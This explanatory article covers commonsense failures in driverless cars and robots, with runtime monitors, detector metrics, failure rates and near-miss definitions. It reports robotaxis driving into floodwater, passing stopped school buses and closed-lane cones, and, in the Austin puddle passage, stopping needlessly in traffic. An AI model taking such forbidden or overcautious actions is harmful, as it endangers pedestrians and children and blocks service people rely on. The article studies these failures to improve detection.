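# Commonsense failures in autonomous AI systems: near misses and the evaluation of runtime detectors

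## Autonomous systems, runtime detectors and how an error becomes harm

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless taxi, delivery drone or warehouse robot, that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and does it without a person directing each step. A commonsense failure occurs when such a machine does something that almost any bystander would see is wrong, even though its sensors work and its software runs exactly as written. To catch these failures as they happen, engineers can add a runtime detector, or monitor, that watches the system and raises an alarm when something seems wrong.

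On 20 April 2026 an empty taxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The current swept the car into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Rainfall at the city's airport had reached 4.42 inches that day, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026), and two flash flood warnings were in force in the area, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than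 3,500 self-driving cars*. Another empty Waymo had got stuck in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, all able to run the company's fifth- or sixth-generation driving software with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The company wrote that on faster roads, a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, so outsiders can only guess why this happens.

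### From error to harm

An error is a wrong internal result, such as a false label or a bad inference, whether or not it affects what the system does. A hazardous state is a situation that can lead to harm unless something prevents it. Harm is injury or damage.

In San Antonio the car correctly detected the water, so the error arose between detection and the decision to continue. The software may have underestimated the depth, or it may have judged the depth well enough but had no instruction stronger than to slow down. Either way, the car entered a hazardous state when it kept driving towards the water. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA identified the danger as loss of control, which increases the risk of a crash or injury. Harm occurred when the current caught the car, and it was limited to property damage because the taxi happened to be empty.

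Many errors never lead to harm. If a camera system misses a stopped lorry in a single frame and finds it in the next, the car brakes a fraction of a second late and still stops in good time. If the miss lasts for several seconds, harder braking may no longer make up for it. Harm also depends on circumstances outside the car, since a failure to brake has no effect on an empty road. Even a hazardous state can end well, because the driver ahead moves off or the water turns out to be shallow. A near miss is, roughly, an episode that reaches a hazardous state and ends without harm, when a small change would have led to harm. If the water had been a little lower, the same decision by the same software might have only left the car wet, and there might have been no recall.

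A system may also be unable to avoid harm before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it hasn't broken a safety rule yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The paper therefore distinguishes the constraint set, which contains the states in which a system currently meets its safety constraints, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which its controls can keep it within those constraints indefinitely. Similarly, a car approaching a flooded road eventually gets too close to stop before the water, even if someone then notices the flood.

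### The parts of a monitored system

An autonomous car repeats a loop many times a second. It senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser. It interprets the readings, classifying them as lanes, vehicles, people or water and estimating where moving objects will go next. It plans a path and a speed. Then it acts by steering, braking or accelerating, and the sensors pick up the changed scene. A warehouse robot uses much the same loop but also controls an arm and a gripper.

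A mistake at one stage passes to the next, even if the next stage works perfectly. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) describe a car turning right at a T-junction while a pedestrian walked towards its path. The cameras detected the pedestrian, and the software tracked the movement correctly but failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross. The car did not slow down, and the human driver took over.

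In that car, the driver served as both detector and fallback. A fallback is whatever the system does after an alarm, such as stopping, slowing down or calling a person. Where no driver is present, the detector is a separate component outside the control loop, and the fallback acts when the detector raises an alarm. Hobbs and colleagues call the combination run time assurance. A monitor watches the system's state and the main controller's commands. Acceptable commands go through unchanged, but when a command would make the system unsafe, a backup controller replaces or alters it. The monitor does not need to know how the main controller works inside, which is much of the method's appeal when that controller is a neural network that nobody can fully check.

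The main controller can also be a person, as in the paper's opening example. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times over the radio, but the pilot could not respond to either. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The warnings were correct, but preventing a crash required a fallback that could act without the pilot.

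That system had an advantage over a commonsense detector because engineers can define a ground collision in advance and compute from height, speed and heading when one is about to happen. Nobody can write such a formula for every situation that a sensible person would avoid.

On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo first responded by narrowing the conditions in which its cars may operate, using weather-related controls and map changes, so that fewer cars would encounter a flooded fast road. This kind of restriction acts earlier than a runtime detector, but it helps only if a warning comes before the flooding. On 20 May, with the restrictions in force, another empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding had come before any flash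 flood advisory. It did not answer the paper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from something like a broken water main. Pulling over is a fallback, but choosing where to do it also takes common sense. One rider told AJC that her taxi first got stuck while trying to pull over for safety, into a flooded church car park.

Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo had suspended service in six cities by 25 May. Service in San Antonio resumed in September, with new software in the cars. Waymo says the cars now detect floodwater better and adjust their navigation to it, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), but the article gives no figures for the improvement. In November, Waymo still suspended its Bay Area service during heavy rain and local flooding,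 according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

### Common sense

Commonsense knowledge is what nearly every adult knows about how the everyday world works without having studied it. For example, brown water across a road hides its depth, and moving water can push a car sideways. A ball that rolls out between parked cars may have a child running after it. A pan stays hot for a while after somebody turns off the stove.

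People rarely write down commonsense knowledge because they rarely need to, and a programmer who tries will leave gaps. For example, "slow down for water" is a good rule for puddles, and a human driver knows roughly when it stops applying without needing a second rule.

A commonsense failure is a judgement or action that most ordinary people, given the information the system had, would reject without special training. The definition specifies the available information to exclude failures of perception. A Waymo that never registered the water would also have ended up in the creek, but because it failed to perceive the hazard, not because it lacked common sense.

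### Danger without a broken part

Traditional safety engineering for cars focuses mainly on faults, which occur when parts or programs stop working as their designers specified. Examples include a flipped bit in a memory cell and a program that locks up. The automotive standard ISO 26262 covers faults. A car can also be dangerous without any fault, and in 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a separate standard for that problem, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies.

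An insufficiency can lie in the specification, if the designers asked for the wrong thing or left something out. It can also lie in performance, if the specification is right but the sensors or algorithms are not good enough to meet it. It often goes unnoticed until an outside circumstance exposes it, such as heavy rain, glare or an unusual road user. The standard's term for such a circumstance is a triggering condition.

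The San Antonio flood fits this description well. The software may have had no instruction to stop for deep water, which would be a failure of specification, or it may have misjudged the water, which would be a failure of performance. The blank field in the recall report leaves both possibilities open. The estimate of 100 percent also fits, because a gap in shared software exists in every car that runs it, whereas a worn part fails only in some cars.

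Fu and colleagues studied how much of the trouble in automated driving comes from insufficiencies. They classified more than 2,500 disengagements, moments when automated driving ends and a human driver typically takes over, from the reports that companies filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021. Insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. They also watched a little over ten hours of public road-test video, covering nine brands of system, and found 71 scenes in which the car's understanding of its surroundings or its plan was wrong. They judged that 62 of these could have led to a collision or a hazardous situation if the driver had not stepped in or other people on the road had behaved differently.

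Both sources are flawed samples. Companies describe their disengagements in very different detail, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, and the videos are only those people chose to publish. The disengagement figures are also from 2021, and the cars have changed considerably since. The evidence is good enough to conclude that insufficiencies are much more common than faults, but not to rely on the exact ratio.

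An observer needs a standard to call something an insufficiency, and Fu and colleagues used three: the true state of the world, the traffic rules and human intuition. They applied human intuition to motion plans that were unsafe, indeterminate or counter-intuitive. Human intuition is the closest of the three to common sense and the hardest to write into a specification.

### The four outcomes of a detector

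At any moment a failure is either occurring or not, and a detector either raises an alarm or stays silent. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | A failure is occurring | No failure is occurring |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector raises an alarm** | Caught failure | False alarm |
| **Detector stays silent** | Missed failure | Correct silence |

A commonsense detector has to detect the car's failure rather than the flood. If a car meets deep water and stops on its own, it has not failed, and an alarm about its behaviour would be false. A detector in the San Antonio car would have had to flag the decision to drive on.

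Three measures follow from counting the outcomes:

- Recall is the share of real failures that the detector catches: caught failures ÷ (caught failures + missed failures). The word has nothing to do with a recall of vehicles.
- The false alarm rate is the share of failure-free cases in which the detector raises an alarm: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences).
- Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to a real failure: caught failures ÷ (caught failures + false alarms).

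Suppose, with invented numbers, that driverless cars approach standing water 200 times, and that in 20 of these cases the car is about to drive into water too deep for it. The detector raises an alarm in 16 of the 20 and in 9 of the other 180. Its recall is 80 percent (16 of 20), and its false alarm rate is 5 percent (9 of 180). Of its 25 alarms, 16 were right, so its precision is 64 percent.

People easily confuse the last two figures because both concern false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of cases with nothing wrong that set off the detector. Precision is the share of alarms that were set off by real failures, so it describes the cases that the person answering the alarms has to handle. Precision falls when failures become rarer, even if the other two measures stay the same.

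No single measure is enough to evaluate a detector, because one that always sounds an alarm has perfect recall and one that never does has a false alarm rate of zero, yet both are useless. Filling in the table also requires deciding, case by case, whether a failure really occurred, and people can disagree about that when the standard is common sense.

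## What counts as a commonsense failure

Nobody can fill in such a table without a rule for deciding which episodes are failures. The definition of a commonsense failure sets three conditions, and an episode has to meet all of them:

- The system had the information it needed to get the judgement or action right.
- Most ordinary people, given that information, would reject what the system concluded or did.
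- They would need no special training to reject it.

The conditions matter because different failures need different repairs. A better camera helps a car that missed a hazard, but it would not have helped the San Antonio taxi, which had already detected the water.

### The system had the information

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under a trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the car's data that he was using Autopilot, Tesla's system for keeping speed and lane. Autopilot had failed to detect the trailer's white side against a bright sky, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. This was a sensing error rather than a commonsense failure, because the software hadn't registered the trailer, and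 a person with only the same information would have driven on too.

A camera may capture something that the software never picks out, so evaluators need a test for whether the system had enough information to show that its action was wrong. One workable test is to give a person the list of objects, with their positions and speeds, that the perception software passed to the planning software. If the person can tell from the list that the action was wrong, the system had the information. Some systems produce no such list because they use a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering, so the person has to look at the images instead. More failures then pass the test, because anything plainly visible in the images counts as information. Two companies could therefore report different numbers of commonsense failures for identical driving.

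The test also has to consider everything the system registered during the episode, not just at the moment it acted. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless car company. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her under the car, so it followed its programming for a collision and pulled over, dragging her 20 feet. Judged only on what the system detected at that moment, this was another sensing error. But FreightWaves reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University found the software had lost track of the woman after the impact, which implies that it had been tracking her before. Anyone who hits a pedestrian and then can't see her will suspect that she is under the car. When the earlier tracking is taken into account, the decision to move off looks like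 a commonsense failure.

### Ordinary people would reject it

The standard is how people judge an action rather than how it turned out, because a foolish action can end well and a sensible one can end badly. It uses the judgment of ordinary people rather than experts because a passenger or passer-by can spot these failures. Most people must agree, but not all, because someone will defend almost any action.

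The definition covers judgements as well as actions. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Mahmud, Barua and colleagues, 2026) describes commonsense reasoning as combining what a system can see with background knowledge of how the world usually works. In one of its examples, software detects a cup floating in mid-air. Anyone who knows that cups need something to stand on can reject that result, even if no robot has acted on it.

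Excess caution also counts as a commonsense failure. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo caught on camera stalled by puddle on Austin road* reports that a Waymo stopped in a lane of North Lamar Boulevard in Austin, Texas, during a rainstorm, at a spot where water lay across the road. Other vehicles had to go around the Waymo. Newswav's *Waymo robotaxi stumped by puddle in worrying sign for London rollout* describes footage of other cars driving through the puddle easily. The Waymo appears to have stopped because of the water, but the company did not respond to the station's request for comment, according to Futurism.

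Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV (2026) that driverless cars, like people, can struggle to tell how deep a puddle is. But a person who can't judge the depth can still watch whether other cars get through, and the traffic around the Waymo was driving through the water. In the same storm, at least two other Waymos drove into a flooded stretch elsewhere in the city and stopped in the water.

In the 2023 slides *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, Gilpin places autonomous vehicles at two extremes, very cautious and not cautious, and attributes both to a lack of common sense. If only dangerous actions counted as failures, a company could report no flood failures by making its cars stop for every puddle.

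### Rejecting it takes no special training

"Special training" here means instruction that a competent adult could easily have missed, such as a driving course. It doesn't include things everyone learns without lessons, such as that it's hard to tell how deep water is by looking at it. Driving takes training, so the best judge for this condition is a passenger who has never held a licence. Such a passenger can see that a car shouldn't enter a river but may not know who goes first at a four-way stop.

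School buses illustrate the difference between a learned rule and common sense. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Britain has no such law, so a British visitor may not know that it is illegal to pass a stopped bus on the far side of a wide American road. The visitor would still know, without being taught a rule, to stop for a child crossing in front of the car.

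### Hardware faults and unfamiliar inputs

A car might roll past a school bus because its brake jammed or because its software directed it to pass. Repairing or replacing parts would fix only the first problem. When Waymo recalled its software because its cars had passed school buses, it stated that the sensors had remained fully functional during these episodes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

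Unfamiliar inputs are situations unlike those in a system's training data. Engineers worry about them because neural networks tend to be less reliable on such inputs. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars when a major power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights in December 2025.

A commonsense failure depends on how the system responds, not on whether the input is unfamiliar. Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, yet they still drove past some of them. A system can also respond sensibly to something new. Software that flags only unfamiliar scenes would therefore miss many commonsense failures and raise false alarms.

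### School buses in Austin

In a letter to Waymo, the Austin Independent School District documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses that school year. One car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) dates the letter to 20 November 2025.

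Waymo explained the cause in its recall report to NHTSA. It had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In mid-September 2025, it widely deployed a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car could stop for a school bus, infer that it might be blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the way.

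The car had the information it needed, since it had already begun to yield to the bus. Most people would reject its conclusion without knowing any traffic law, because a bus with its stop arm out is waiting for children, not for the road to clear. The judgement was therefore a commonsense failure every time. The action that followed was also a commonsense failure when a student was still in the road, but when no child was near, it broke only a learned rule.

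An episode in Atlanta is harder to classify. Waymo said that its car approached the bus from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and that it kept a safe distance from the children, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. If so, the car could not see the official signal to stop. But regulators said the car first stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of it while students were getting off. Children leaving a bus are a reason to wait even without a sign. Most people would probably object to driving on, but it would be worth asking them about a slow pass at a distance.

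Government Technology reports that five of the 19 Austin violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which assured the district that software updates were in place. Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet, and these violations don't prove that it failed.

Violations continued after the installation, and at least one had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

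Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether "the system" includes the remote staff. The car alone stopped, asked for help and then acted on a false answer from a source it had reason to trust. With the staff included, the system had enough information to stop for the bus but drove on anyway. Evaluators have to choose a definition before they count failures. Including the staff makes more sense for passengers and schoolchildren, who depend on the whole service.

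Five other vehicles also passed that bus, four while the Waymo was waiting and one behind it when it drove on. This is compatible with a definition that relies on ordinary people, because the definition depends on what they would judge with the information in front of them, not on what they do in traffic. People often do things that they would condemn if someone showed them a video, especially when they are late or distracted. Some of those drivers may also have thought they had no duty to stop, which would be ignorance of a learned rule.

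On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether Waymo's fix was adequate, because most of the violations had happened after the company finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

### Closed freeways

In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The company described two groups of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

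Waymo said the software in the Bay Area cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car makes a commonsense failure if it registers a line of cones and drives through it to avoid some lesser hazard, but if it never registers the zone, the failure is a sensing error, at least under the test that uses the list of detected objects. Waymo's fix covers both possibilities by improving recognition, changing the priorities and making cars slow down when they may be in a construction zone.

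None of the six Phoenix events count by that test, but some or all of the seven Bay Area events might. If the judges look at the camera images instead, all 13 events may count, because a person can easily read a closure sign. An outsider working from the recall report can only give a range for the number of failures.

### Traffic lights on a truck

In June 2021, the owner of a Tesla Model 3 posted a video of his car's display, filmed while the car was on Autopilot at around 80 miles per hour. The display showed traffic lights streaming towards the car on an open highway. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* explains that he was following a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. The car never tried to brake for them.

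The label was correct, because the objects were traffic lights, though *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021) points out that one can argue either way about whether the computer was right. The mistake was to show cargo as signals standing on the road. Gilpin writes that a person would notice that the lights are on top of the truck, unlit, and moving at the truck's speed. A system that tracks objects has all three facts. The display therefore showed a commonsense failure of judgement, but no failure of action. The display may not even show what the driving software concluded, since software can draw a signal on a screen and ignore it when planning.

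The same misjudgement can cause trouble in a car with simpler rules. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a billboard showing a stop sign and a truck carrying a traffic light. The simulated car stops temporarily for any stop sign it detects, so the researchers added the billboard to see whether it would make the car stop unnecessarily.

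Some judgements are plausible but false. Suppose a camera system labels a postbox as an adult standing on the pavement. A person who saw only the label, size and position would accept the label, because an adult could be that size and stand there. This is a sensing error, and a reasonableness monitor, which checks whether a system's conclusions make sense, would not flag it.

Whether an error counts as a commonsense failure can change as more information arrives. Futurism's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light* reports another case, in which Autopilot mistook the Moon for a yellow traffic light. In a single image, a yellow disc above the road could pass for a signal. But the display showed one yellow light after another along an empty highway, which almost anyone would reject as implausible.

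### Objections to the definition

The most obvious objection is that people disagree about what is common sense. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts measured this disagreement in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They had 2,046 people rate 4,407 claims on many subjects, then looked at whether participants agreed about each claim and knew that others agreed. Plainly worded, factual claims about everyday physical reality were the most commonsensical. But only a small fraction of people agreed on more than a small fraction of the claims.

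This supports using the definition for matters of physical reality, such as floodwater and traffic cones. It gives less support for using it on questions of manners, such as how long to wait behind a double-parked van. Also, people who disagree about a general claim may still agree about a specific scene, such as a particular car in a flood.

The practical reply is to measure how many people agree in each case. If 16 of 20 people reject an action, the share of the population that would reject it could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. If 80 of 100 reject it, the range narrows to 71 to 87 percent. Commentators often skip this step. Carscoops' *Waymo's Self-Driving Brain Can't Spot A Closed Freeway* claims that 99 percent of human drivers would not make such mistakes but cites no survey.

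Hindsight is a more serious problem because it can bias everyone in the same direction. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event ended judge that ending to have been more likely than people who don't. Someone who has seen a taxi in a creek will find the decision to drive on more obviously foolish than someone who has only seen brown water across a road.

A fair procedure stops the recording at the moment of decision so that the judges don't see the outcome. It also mixes in episodes that ended well and episodes in which the car behaved properly, so the judges can't assume every clip shows a mistake. This removes most of the outcome's influence but not all of it, because someone still has to choose the clips, and people tend to notice episodes that ended badly.

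A third objection is that "common sense" does not name a single ability. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) argues that calls for AI with common sense don't make clear what it would mean for a system to have it. Knowing that cups fall and guessing that a pedestrian is about to cross seem to be different skills.

The definition does not require common sense to be a single skill, because it identifies failures by how people judge the result, regardless of what went wrong inside the system. Success in handling one kind of failure is therefore little evidence of success with the others, and a single "common sense score" would hide the differences. Waymo, for example, needed separate recalls for school buses, floods and closed freeways, and a fix for one problem would not have prevented the others.

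### Commonsense question sets

Researchers also test common sense with benchmarks, which are sets of questions. In HellaSwag, one of the best known, a model reads the beginning of a short everyday description and chooses the right continuation from four. When Rowan Zellers and colleagues released it in 2019, people answered more than 95 percent of the questions correctly, and the best models less than 48 percent. In 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3 percent for GPT-4. A 2026 model can beat that by less than five percentage points, so HellaSwag is a poor measure of how much models have improved since.

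The questions in commonsense benchmarks are often faulty. Ernest Davis listed 139 such benchmarks in *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2023) and concluded that flaws were common and that many aspects of common sense remained untested. In *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), Pavel Chizhov and colleagues audited HellaSwag and found typing errors, ungrammatical text, misleading prompts and questions with more than one equally good answer. When they removed the question text or replaced it with meaningless filler, leaving only the possible answers intact, more than 65 percent of the models' choices stayed the same. A model that makes the same choice without the question may be relying on the wording of the answers.

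Even a flawless set of questions would not measure how often a model fails on the road. A question alerts the model to the problem, while a driving system has to detect the problem unprompted. The mix of questions also differs from the mix of situations on the road, so the average score on the questions can't be used as a failure rate for a week of driving. Finally, someone who knows the answer may still fail to use it, like the person in Michigan who answered "No" but would surely have passed a written test about school buses.

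Benchmarks are also too small to rule out rare failures. If a model answers 10,000 questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. This follows from the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval at roughly 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. A fleet that met 3,000 school buses a week and failed at that rate would make about one mistake a week. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly argues that benchmark scores are useful but not enough for complex AI systems in general, and that organisations need to monitor the whole system in use.

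### Failures per mile, per hour and per encounter

A failure rate in operation is the number of failures divided by the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which they could have occurred. Both numbers depend on choices. The school bus cases have at least five published counts:

| Who counted | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 | Citations linked to one software behaviour, 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
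| Austin school district, November 2025 | 19 | Illegal passings of its buses that school year |
| Austin school district, 5 December 2025 | 20 | The same, two weeks later |
| Austin school district, January 2026 | 23 | The same, after the recall |
| Atlanta schools, January 2026 | 9 | Illegal passings since May 2025 |

The January figures come from *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), and the December figure comes from CBS News.

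Waymo's 12 citations fell within 51 days. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at 2 million miles a week, according to NPR. At that pace, the fleet drove about 14.6 million miles in those 51 days, with about 0.8 citations per million miles. Because there were so few citations, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 0.4 to 1.4 per million miles.

Most of those miles had no school bus in sight, so a rate per mile can make these failures sound rarer than they are when a car meets a stopped bus. The number of such meetings is a better measure of exposure, since a car could fail in this way only then. Waymo has said only that its cars have "thousands" of school bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, the 12 citations amount to about one in every 1,800 encounters. The rate per stopped bus would be higher if Waymo's figure includes moving buses.

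For a warehouse robot that stands at a bench, a rate per hour makes more sense than a rate per mile. Multiplying the rate per mile by the average speed gives the rate per hour. At an assumed 20 miles per hour, one citation per 1.2 million miles is one per 60,000 hours of driving.

All of these figures are probably too low. Cameras on the buses recorded the Austin violations, so a violation involving a bus without a camera would have left no such evidence. The first event that Waymo later linked to the software happened on 22 September. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and it led to no citation. NHTSA considered it highly likely that other similar incidents had occurred. To measure the rate properly, a company would have to log every encounter, including those that went well, and have people judge a random sample.

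The significance of Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026 also depends on how many stopped school buses its cars met. Schools close for much of the summer, so the cars would have met few in several of those months. If they had met 3,000 stopped buses with working cameras in that time, the rule of three would put the highest plausible citation rate at about one in 1,000, which is too high to rule out the earlier rate of one in 1,800.

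Comparisons with human drivers also require exposure figures. Waymo has pointed out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so comparing total violations doesn't show which is safer per encounter.

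Crash rates can't replace a count of commonsense failures either. In *Autonomous cars need common sense*, Raichelgauz notes that Waymo reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over more than 220 million miles. Yet none of the school bus violations in the recall caused a collision, so they would not appear in that figure. Raichelgauz argues for measuring common sense continuously, even in routine driving. He runs Autobrains, which develops driving software, so he has an interest in the argument, but the gap he describes is real. Koopman and Widen, who write about how safe an autonomous vehicle needs to be, likewise treat a lower overall risk than human drivers as only one requirement. They also require that the computer avoid driving negligently and not shift risk onto vulnerable people.

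It makes sense to count failures by episode rather than by wrong result. A car that misjudges a bus for four seconds may produce dozens of wrong results, since its software updates many times a second, but it makes one bad decision. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a useful test for grouping episodes by type: two incidents belong to the same failure mode if the same specific measure would detect or prevent both. General advice such as "be more careful" does not count as a measure.

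By this test, the autumn violations and the one on 12 January belong to different failure modes. The November update stopped cars from prioritizing clearing the way for a school bus. The January violation happened because a person in Michigan gave the wrong answer, which the update could not prevent. Counting both in a single total for Austin makes it hard to tell whether the fix worked.

### Yes-or-no and graded judgements

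Calculating a failure rate requires a yes-or-no decision about each episode, which hides how strongly people agreed. Suppose that 100 people judge each of ten episodes, and that the shares who reject the system's action are 95, 92, 90, 84, 71, 66, 58, 40, 22 and 10 percent. Seven episodes count as failures if a simple majority is enough, but only four do if the threshold is 80 percent. The reported failure rate drops from 70 to 40 percent even though the system's behavior is the same.

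The word "most" in the definition suggests a simple majority. Researchers can also publish the percentages, so that others can apply a stricter threshold and see which episodes fell near the cutoff. They need to set the threshold before seeing the results, because a company that sets it afterwards can pick whichever makes its cars look best. Severity needs a separate scale, since people may all agree that stopping for a puddle was silly without thinking it as bad as driving past a child.

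Evaluations should grade a detector's reasons as well as its verdicts. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified driving scenes as normal or anomalous. It correctly flagged a truck carrying a traffic light, but only because the truck seemed misaligned. It mentioned the light only to say that it could not tell the colour. A yes-or-no score would count this as a success. In another image, GPT-4o did not mention the traffic light and classified the truck as normal, possibly because it was trained mostly on real photographs rather than simulated scenes.

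## What counts as a near miss

How foolish a decision was and how close it came to hurting someone are separate questions. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction makes the same mistake as one that runs a red light in front of a pedestrian, but only the second car nearly hurts someone. Neither event would appear in a record of injuries, and a record of red-light violations would not distinguish between them.

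On 14 December 2016, the day Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, a taxi's dash camera filmed one of them running a red light without hitting anyone. The taxi had stopped for the light, and the Volvo rolled through a few seconds later, according to Business Insider's *Video shows a self-driving Uber running a red light*. Uber blamed human error, but the New York Times later reported that the company's mapping software had missed at least six red lights (Fortune, 2017). If the software never registered the lights, this was a sensing error rather than a commonsense failure, but either can lead to a near miss.

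### Definitions in use

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) defines a near miss as an incident that injured nobody and damaged nothing, but in which "a slight shift in time or position" could easily have led to injury or damage. An investigator applying this definition imagines the same events happening a moment earlier or a step to the side, but OSHA gives no figure for how large a shift counts as "slight".

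The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems. Its editors count both actual harm and "near harm" as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes near harm as behaviour that would have caused harm if not for "other environmental factors", and gives the Uber red lights as an example. The editors use a separate category, "issues", for harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

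The AI Incident Database's entry for the Uber case, *Uber Autonomous Cars Running Red Lights*, is misleading. It lists pedestrians and motorists as "harmed", which appears to be standard wording for every entry, and dates the incident to August 2014, more than two years before the filmed run. A researcher who counted injuries from such entries would get the wrong total.

In *Name it to tame it*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves the term "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm, which can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. This category includes both a car narrowly missing a pedestrian and a dangerous flaw in a fleet's software that has not yet shown up on the road.

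Paeth and colleagues plan to align their "issues" with the OECD's hazards. The Uber case would still be an incident in their database but a hazard under the OECD's definition.

The European Union's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law from 2022, defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but that "was successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". This covers an attack that a firewall blocked as well as one that failed by chance. The wording is useful for comparison because it explicitly includes successful prevention, although the directive doesn't apply to how a car drives.

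The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", all of which involve actual harm. The table applies the five definitions to three invented events.

| | A car runs a red light and just misses a pedestrian | An automatic brake stops a car well short of a pedestrian | Testers find that a car's software would enter deep water, before any car has done so |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OSHA** | Near miss | Probably not a near miss | Not a near miss |
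| **AI Incident Database** | Incident | Unclear | Issue |
| **OECD** | Hazard | Probably a hazard | Hazard |
| **NIS2, by analogy** | Near miss | Near miss | Not a near miss |
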